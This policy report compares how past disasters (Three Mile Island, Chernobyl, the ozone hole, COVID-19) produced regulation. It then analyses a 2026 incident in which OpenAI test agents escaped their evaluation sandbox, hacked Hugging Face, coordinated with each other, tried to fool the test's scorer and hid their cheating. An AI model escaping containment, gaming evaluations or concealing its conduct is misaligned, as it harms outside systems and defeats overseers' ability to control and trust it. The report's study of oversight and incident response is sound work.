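On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after equipment failures and operator mistakes. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. A film about a nearly identical accident and a cover-up had opened twelve days earlier, which probably made the news more frightening.

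After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led the United States to reform operator training, emergency planning and control room design. Some of this work had already begun. In December 1978 a federal task force had recommended planning zones of about ten miles around reactors, and the regulator adopted them after the accident. By the end of 1979 the industry had also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspected plants and let companies compare their performance, so companies that ran their plants badly faced criticism from their peers.

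The country hasn't had a comparable reactor accident since. The reforms may be the reason, but serious accidents are so rare that decades without one would be quite likely anyway. There were also considerable drawbacks. Companies cancelled many planned reactors, although orders had already been falling, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012.

Other countries studied the accident and changed their training, but did not negotiate a treaty. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear matters, began sending teams to review the safety of plants that invited them.

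The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. It then played down the accident and gave a full account only in late August. In September, countries adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One obliges them to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other sets out how they will help each other.

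The agency made this speed possible. Both Cold War blocs already belonged to it, and its staff included nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. In 1984 and 1985 it had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and sending help, which the negotiators could turn into obligations. By comparison, the landmine treaty took 14 months, even with an unusually fast procedure.

The conventions were also fairly easy for governments to accept, because they did not require any country to close a reactor or meet a safety standard. They can reduce the harm after an accident by giving neighbouring countries time to protect people, but they do little to prevent one. Prevention depended more on other changes, including the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which plant operators founded after Chernobyl and modelled on INPO, the American body created after the smaller accident at Three Mile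 Island.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and this "hole" made the danger easy to picture.

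By then, countries had already signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on the problem but set no limits on CFCs. The UN Environment Programme had years of experience bringing them together. DuPont, a large chemical company, dropped its opposition because it expected to profit from substitutes. The anti-regulatory Reagan administration supported strong controls, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing.

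The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It began with modest cuts to ozone-depleting substances, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and let members tighten the limits later. Members also added a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out 98% of these substances compared with 1990. Of the cases here, this one has the best evidence that the response removed most of the cause of the danger.

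### COVID-19 and the money for the next pandemic

The US Congress passed its first emergency spending law for COVID-19, worth $8.3 billion, 36 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. Three weeks later it passed another, worth about $2 trillion. US relief spending eventually reached about $4.6 trillion, some of which paid for Operation Warp Speed, the government programme that accelerated vaccines.

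In September 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House published a $65.3 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics over seven to ten years. In March 2022 the president asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years. Congress approved neither sum, but in December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and changed the powers of some health agencies.

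The larger request was less than 2% of the $4.6 trillion in emergency spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of that money supported households and businesses through a crisis already under way. Even so, Congress had just seen what a pandemic could cost and still declined to spend a far smaller amount to prevent or limit the next one. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief after a disaster but not preparation for one.

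International action was slow as well. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to stronger reporting rules, and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 led mostly to calls for better preparation. After COVID-19 broke out, governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, which they adopted in May 2025. The WHO can't enforce it, the United States has not joined, and the negotiators left the rules for sharing pathogen samples to further talks. Chatham House treats the pandemic as the failure that AI governance should avoid, and blames that failure partly on disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and competition for vaccines.

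### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison of several of these cases, written for people who work on AI governance, suggests that a crisis is more likely to produce an international agreement under five conditions:

1. an institution that can bring countries together and draft a treaty already exists;
2. the cause is clear;
3. the harm crosses borders;
4. the main countries have political reasons to cooperate;
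5. a workable solution is ready.

Fukushima is a useful comparison with Chernobyl because both accidents received the maximum severity rating. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled cooling at the Japanese nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Governments could work through the IAEA and the cause was clear, but other countries suffered little direct harm. Governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to an existing safety treaty, but countries couldn't agree on it and issued a declaration instead in 2015.

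The table applies the conditions to five cases. Some entries are debatable, particularly those on politics.

| Case | Existing institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
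| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limits, later tightened |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty after five years |

All five cases had an existing institution, but only two led to a strong response, so an institution alone isn't enough. Politics were aligned only in those two cases. But alignment is also the easiest condition to infer from the outcome, because when countries sign a treaty, we tend to conclude that their interests must have matched.

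A clear cause may matter less than the list implies. A strong theory and a measurable danger were enough for countries to sign the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments could see that COVID-19 was killing people without knowing where the virus came from, but the dispute over its origin made them less willing to trust each other. An AI incident could create the same distrust if everyone agreed that an AI agent had done the damage but two governments blamed each other for releasing it.

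The thalidomide case suggests a refinement to the third condition: harm in many countries creates a need for a treaty mostly when no country can keep the danger out alone. Companies sold thalidomide in more than 40 countries, but each government could protect its own people by banning it, and the main responses were national.

Individual countries can respond strongly to a disaster even when the international response is weak, as it was after Fukushima. Germany decided within four months of the accident to close all its reactors by 2022. It had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010, so its politicians could return to a plan they already knew. A foreign disaster can evidently change domestic policy where people were already debating the subject.

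### Famous cases make poor evidence

People remember these events partly because governments acted afterwards, as they did after the attacks of September 2001, so anyone who studies only famous disasters will overestimate how often a disaster leads to a law. The five conditions also came from some of the same cases that appear to support them. With five conditions and only a handful of cases, a pattern could appear even if most of the conditions made no difference.

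A fair sample would include events regardless of what governments did afterward. For example, a researcher could take every nuclear accident above a fixed severity rating. The list would include the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym, which the Soviet Union kept secret for decades, and the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where an abandoned radiotherapy source killed four people. Neither led to a treaty within a few years. The researcher would also need to include near misses, which are harder to find because the people involved often keep them quiet.

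The sample should also include periods without a disaster, because governments sometimes act without one, as they did when they agreed treaties on Antarctica and outer space. Suppose that a major law followed 12 of 80 serious incidents within two years, and that similar laws passed in 4 of 80 comparable periods without an incident. An incident would then triple the chance of a law, from 5% to 15%, but no major law would follow 85% of incidents within two years. Both figures would help a ministry decide how much work to put into a draft law.

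Counting laws is also too crude a measure, because a large response can be mistaken. For example, the US government's 1976 swine flu programme prepared for a pandemic that never came. A researcher would have to record whether each measure reduced the danger and what it cost, which is much harder than finding out when a law was passed.

The individual histories still show that a prepared bill can pass quickly and that a crisis can save a failing proposal, but they don't show how often either happens.

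### How far AI resembles these cases

AI has no institution with the IAEA's mix of technical knowledge, broad membership and experience in drafting treaties. Cybersecurity had no such institution either when the WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. According to Chatham House, Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but international rules barely changed, because no institution had the authority to act or a prepared procedure.

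The cause of an AI incident may be harder to establish than the source of nuclear fallout. But as with Chernobyl, the harm could easily cross borders. An AI agent can copy itself to a computer in another country, and a government can't stop that by banning the model at home.

Sputnik seems the closest political comparison. The leading countries see advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, so each may fear that the others will use an agreement to catch up. Chatham House expects cooperation to be most likely after an infrastructure or economic crisis that hurts all the major powers about equally, as the 2008 financial crisis did. For example, if an AI failure stopped card payments in the United States, China and Europe on the same day, none of them could easily treat it as only a rival's problem.

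AI also changes faster than drugs or reactors. If a law lists dangerous systems by name and takes 324 days to pass, developers could release several newer models in that time that the law doesn't cover. A draft should therefore describe what the systems can do.

The ozone case gives less reason to hope for industry support. DuPont could sell its customers substitutes for CFCs, but an AI company has no obvious substitute for its most capable models. It therefore has more reason to oppose a limit on those models than to oppose a requirement to report incidents.

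## What did governments do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The US response to the Hugging Face break-in consisted mainly of bills, a Senate hearing and a voluntary accord with AI companies. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI, and the federal centre that tests AI models still had only $10 million a year. In November voters elected a Congress that seems more willing to regulate AI, but the president still opposes binding rules.

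### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that agents got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code, to try to cheat on the test. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which about 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent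 Congressional Oversight*, cites a Reuters report that the intrusion also affected a customer of a second company, Modal. At the end of July Anthropic reported that its own models had left their test environments and got into outside systems three times. Another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's healthcare system.

### How the incident scores on the eight criteria

The grades below apply the criteria in *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* but are not MIRI's own.

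| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Pass | Governments can still act on what they learned |
| Visceral | Fail | Nobody was hurt and no public service stopped |
| Sudden | Pass | OpenAI disclosed it on one day, and Congress reacted that week |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | It surprised many legislators but fewer security researchers |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI itself said that its models were responsible |
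| Backlash | Uncertain | Some politicians wanted to stop AI development, but most wanted safeguards |
| Response available | Uncertain | There were many proposals and no agreement on one |

The incident's main weakness as a warning shot was that most people had no reason to notice it. Hugging Face is a tool for developers, so a break-in there doesn't empty petrol stations or close hospitals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", but he had more reason to notice it than most people because his company's agents were responsible.

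Some legislators changed their minds about the danger of AI agents, or at least how they talked about it. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the recent incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the havoc agents could cause (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The incident made a larger danger credible to several members of Congress, but the president called that danger a hoax.

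The grade for suddenness could also change, because by September politicians were talking about "incidents" in the plural.

### The first bills

Members of Congress proposed two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on audits and incident reports.

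The White House was more cautious. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The administration was already preparing a voluntary framework for testing models before release and planned to show it to companies in early August.

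At the end of July, dozens of public interest groups and academics sent Congress a letter asking it to investigate. They pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the agents' goals and safeguards. FedScoop wrote that the Republican leaders of Congress might not want an investigation, but that the letter could show what Democrats would pursue if they won a chamber in November.

More proposals followed during the next six weeks. On 24 August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill because of the incident, and hoped a committee would take it up in September. On 3 September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a bill on security standards for AI agents, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026).

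### Insiders' warnings and the Senate hearing

Pressure on Congress grew in September, and the break-in was no longer the only reason. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Solender reports that several bipartisan efforts began in the week after those warnings, and older bills got new attention. Meanwhile, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI about the break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

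None of this led to a vote in Congress. By the middle of the month, House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with a Democrat but wasn't sure it would gain support. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

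On 30 September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI". Altman declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told the senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that people might be less lucky next time. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that many incidents might never become public.

Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause, as makers of other products do. According to MeriTalk, he also planned to make users liable if they deploy agents recklessly, and to let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes but don't build reasonable safeguards. This set him apart from many other Republicans. Joni Ernst and Rick Scott, for example, stressed competition with China.

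Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the senators ended the hearing without agreeing on what to do next. They had several credible witnesses, detailed figures and a clear example, but no shared proposal to vote on.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating the large AI companies. An official confirmed this to Reuters on the day of the hearing. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in can't have been the original reason for it.

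### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before the hearing, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks whether that monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from both. The accord also asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

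The administration has a reasonable case for voluntary measures. The six companies signed the accord 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, before any of the new bills had reached a vote. The companies also know more about their models than any regulator does, and they can replace a useless test within a week, which would be much harder for a legislature.

Johnson also argued that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium. Ernst made a similar point at the hearing, saying that China wouldn't pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego replied that a government that tightly restricts the internet was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. He may well be right, but China could control agents at home and still build more capable models as fast as possible, so his reply doesn't settle whether it would slow down. The objection about China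 matters most for proposals to halt development and is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would hardly slow anyone.

Trump also said that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave this some support at the hearing, saying that negligence law, product liability law and laws against unfair or deceptive practices might apply. But criminal laws usually require proof of what a person intended, which is difficult when an agent acted on its own. Ohm expected years of confusing court decisions. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, asking the court to bar its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

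The accord is weak when a company breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company's agents can still escape from tests, and the board postpones the repair until after a product launch in June. Nobody outside the company could use the accord to order an earlier repair, and the public might never hear about the finding. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies comply.

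In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". That seems fair, although an outside auditor is still better than a company checking only itself. Any auditor will have trouble with the newest models, whether or not the audit is voluntary. Hobbhahn told senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways that humans couldn't fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable solution.

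Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested a compromise in which the industry works out rules first and Congress then turns some of them into law, with consequences for companies that break them. This would use the companies' knowledge without relying on their goodwill forever. The accord could become the first step in this plan if the auditors' methods turn out to be good and Congress adopts them.

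### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump also signed an executive order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*.

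By early November, the White House had said that Trump had formally established the force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. A single office close to the president could be very useful in an emergency because it could quickly decide which agency acts first. But the president's opposition to regulation may limit what the force can recommend, and it isn't yet clear what the force would do if agents broke into a hospital.

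### China and Australia

After a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The summit also covered trade and military matters, so it is hard to say how much, if at all, the summer's incidents contributed to this decision.

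The channel resembles the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that countries adopted after Chernobyl. It could give Beijing a few hours' warning if an American agent escaped and began to copy itself to Chinese computers, but it wouldn't prevent the escape. It would also work only if the government knew about the incident, and in July the first people in a position to know worked for private companies.

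Australia's parliament also held a hearing. Australians had a more direct reason than most to ask questions, after the intrusion into their healthcare data portal. A national parliament can summon witnesses and regulate companies that operate in its country, but it can't inspect a test in California unless OpenAI or the US government cooperates.

### Money for CISA and the testing centre

The incident helped CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, win support from Republicans who had voted against its funding. By 29 July they were arguing to restore its money and staff, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026). The agency had been out of favour with Trump since 2020, when its director called that year's presidential election the most secure in American history.

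The break-in may not have been the only reason for politicians to change their minds about CISA that week. Cyberattacks had hit Minnesota's water systems just before that report, and an election was approaching.

On 12 November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in the 2027 financial year, according to MeriTalk. That is about $77 million, or 3%, more than the year before. The proposal includes more than $60 million to fill critical positions and at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests of civilian agencies. It would also keep at least ten regional offices and a cybersecurity adviser for every state.

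Those local advisers could matter more than the AI tools. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an attacker who used AI to find a way into the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

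The Commerce Department's centre for evaluating new AI models has done worse. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). After the break-in, Obernolte and OpenAI called for it to have more resources. In November it still had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Senate's proposal for CISA would provide six times CAISSI's budget for critical positions alone.

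ABC News also reports that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to findings that suit the industry, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

Unsurprisingly, CISA did better. It already had offices, local advisers and a budget of more than $2.5 billion, which Congress could increase by 3% without deciding anything new about AI. Legislators have to decide what they want the testing centre to do before they can expand it. Obernolte admitted in June that nobody knew exactly how much money the centre needed.

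### What polls and voters said

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI had been developing "too fast". The poll came after the Hugging Face break-in, but AI company insiders and executives were also issuing warnings that month. Without results for the same question from before July, the poll can't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind.

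AI was also a major subject in the congressional elections on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, apparently describing the same poll, reports that 56% called them a "crucial or major factor" (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

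The exit poll question combined AI and data centres, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about escaped agents would have given the same answer. The poll therefore cannot support a candidate's claim that voters demanded a law on AI agents. Local results suggest that data centres mattered a lot, since voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the effect of data centres on electricity prices.

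### The election and the closing session

Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January. Members of the current Congress have continued to introduce AI bills. On 10 November Gottheimer and Lawler introduced one that would require powerful models to undergo government review before release.

House members from both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of November. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to gather information from its contacts in industry and government and tell Congress what happened. It can't force anyone to answer, but it could help members agree on the basic facts before they argue about remedies.

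The AI measures with the best chance of passing in the closing session were export controls on chips, which addressed a different danger. In November a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia increased fears that advanced chips were reaching China. Members of both parties then tried to attach export controls to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. House leaders of both parties supported this. Several chip bills already existed, so supporters had text ready to attach when the scandal broke.

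As of 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, there was still no consensus on what a frontier AI law should include, according to AP. It is a little early to call this a failure, because most of the laws and treaties that followed the earlier disasters took longer. But Congress had already lost the whole summer and autumn to its recess and the election.

### What the incident changed

Several measures that people now connect with the break-in were already under way. The clearest case is the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan published a draft on 4 June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), seven weeks before they introduced the bill.

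| Measure | Before 21 July | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft published on 4 June | Introduced on 23 July, under revision in November |
| Testing centre | House committee advanced a bill for $20 million a year on 25 June | Still on $10 million a year in November |
| Testing models before release | Voluntary scheme ordered on 2 June | Bill for compulsory reviews introduced on 10 November |
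| State audits of AI developers | Illinois signed its law on 6 July | Other states may follow |
| CISA funding | Some Republicans had voted against it | Senate proposal for 3% more |
| Agreement with AI companies | Earlier voluntary commitments under Biden | Accord signed on 29 September |

Congress already favoured a bigger testing centre before the break-in, so the break-in did not produce the $20 million bill. The House science committee had voted for the bill unanimously, and Obernolte had proposed raising the figure to $100 million before withdrawing the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The larger sum would have put the centre ahead of its British counterpart, but Congress has still not paid for a bigger centre.

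Even the AI Kill Switch Act was probably in preparation before 21 July, since bills usually take more than two days to write. Lieu also justified it by citing the administration's earlier use of export controls to hold back two Anthropic models over security concerns. Before OpenAI disclosed anything, Senator Mark Warner had already proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency.

The incident's own effects are easier to see in the details. It gave Subramanyam a reason to add containment rules to an existing bill, and it was the subject of Hawley's hearing. Some Republicans used it to explain why they had changed their position on CISA. The accord's clause about unintended hacking looks like a response to the summer's break-ins. This fits Kingdon's theory fairly well, because the incident mostly sped up or altered existing proposals. But most of the September activity might not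 have happened without the insiders' warnings, and there is no way to test that.

### What stood in the way

Trump was the biggest obstacle. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Congress could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes, Democrats will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to do that. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means at least four Republicans.

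Finding those votes is possible. Hawley already wants strict liability rules, and Moran has put his name to the kill switch bill. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because states were passing their own laws and pressuring Congress.

The second dispute is over whether a federal law should override these state laws, which is called pre-emption. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Technology companies like pre-emption because it would give them one set of rules. Their trade group, CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade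 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI.

Opponents worry that a weak federal law would remove stronger state protections. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, so this worry isn't confined to one party. The administration has since tried to limit state laws without a new statute, partly through a Justice Department task force that challenges them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

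On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor pre-emption, under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. This might win over fellow Democrats who disliked the original bill, but it could lose the Republican support that made the bill promising. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

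Committee rivalry was a smaller problem, and the one least related to AI. Lieu had suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, hadn't ruled it out. In November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. They may also have a reasonable argument, since existing committees have experienced staff and a new one would take months to set up. The Senate hadn't decided whether to create an AI committee either. If agents break into something more important in February, several committees could hold hearings, and Congress might still have to work out which one should write the law.

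## How can a government establish quickly what happened?

A government can learn the basic facts of an AI incident within days if companies have to report it, keep their records and let investigators in. Otherwise the government depends on luck and goodwill. After the attack on Hugging Face began, it took ten days for the public to learn who had broken in, and it might have taken longer if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion and published what it knew.

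### Five questions to settle first

The right remedy depends on the cause. In the invented blackout, an AI agent cut off a city's power. If the agent acted on its own, the eleven other countries whose grids run the same model should disconnect it. If a criminal gang directed it, the police need to find the gang, which could soon switch to another model. If the cause had instead been a faulty router, like the one that stopped American flights in November, a law on AI agents would not fix the fault.

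Investigators should try to answer five questions first:

1. Is the harm continuing?
2. Was AI necessary to it, or would it have happened anyway?
3. Which AI system was involved, and who developed it?
4. Which safeguard failed?
5. Could the same thing happen elsewhere?

Officials can act before they have all five answers. If the harm is continuing, they may have to order a shutdown before they know who is at fault, though they need to know which system to shut down. The last two answers matter most for permanent rules, which can usually wait a few months.

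An early answer may also be wrong in a way that affects the remedy. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been trying to get the solutions to the hacking test they were taking. If that explanation had been complete, hiding the solutions better might have been enough. Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different explanation. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed that cause of cheating.

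### How the facts emerged in 2026

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the dates below.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal software store | – |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the store, and take it offline | 8 |
| 11 July | Agents begin the main attack on Hugging Face | 6 |
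| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 4 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 1 |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at a security conference | 15 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 21 |

OpenAI had even earlier signs. By 26 May, 55 days before the company connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had found a way to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June staff traced the alert to the hacking test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the discovery on 5 July they rebuilt the software store and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that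 agents were leaving each other messages, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face, meanwhile, was investigating the attack on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, that the company didn't know which model was behind it, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face had used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Its first attempt failed because the safety filters on commercial frontier models couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the real attack data. It then switched to a model that anyone can download and ran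 it on its own machines. A government laboratory could have the same trouble, so it should choose and test a model for this work before it needs one.

The two companies connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. When it warned Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

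Even after the disclosure, OpenAI couldn't be sure that it had shut everything down. On 29 July, eight days after the disclosure, it found and stopped one more version of the same family of models. By then it had also found that the agents had used four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such later changes don't mean the early reporting failed, so long as nobody makes them silently. A ministry could follow the same rule by publishing what it knows on the second day and dating every correction.

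By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood, another independent research organisation, had published one of 91 pages (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). But the public had better answers to some of the five questions than to others. It knew which models were involved, but relied mainly on OpenAI's own account of which safeguards had failed.

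Reporting took much longer in the Australian healthcare case. An OpenAI agent reportedly got into the Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government received a report only in September, at least nine weeks later. If the agent had altered patients' records, doctors could have relied on the false entries throughout that time. When a victim doesn't notice an intrusion, the victim and its government both have to wait for the developer to find it.

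### A proposed incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a law with three phases, whose parts are borrowed from American rules on aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

In the first phase, preparation, a company writes a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in this argument counts as an incident. Suppose a company claims that its model can't help a programmer without security training break into a realistic network. If a student with no such training uses the model to break into a practice copy of a bank's network, the company has an incident to report, even though nobody has lost money.

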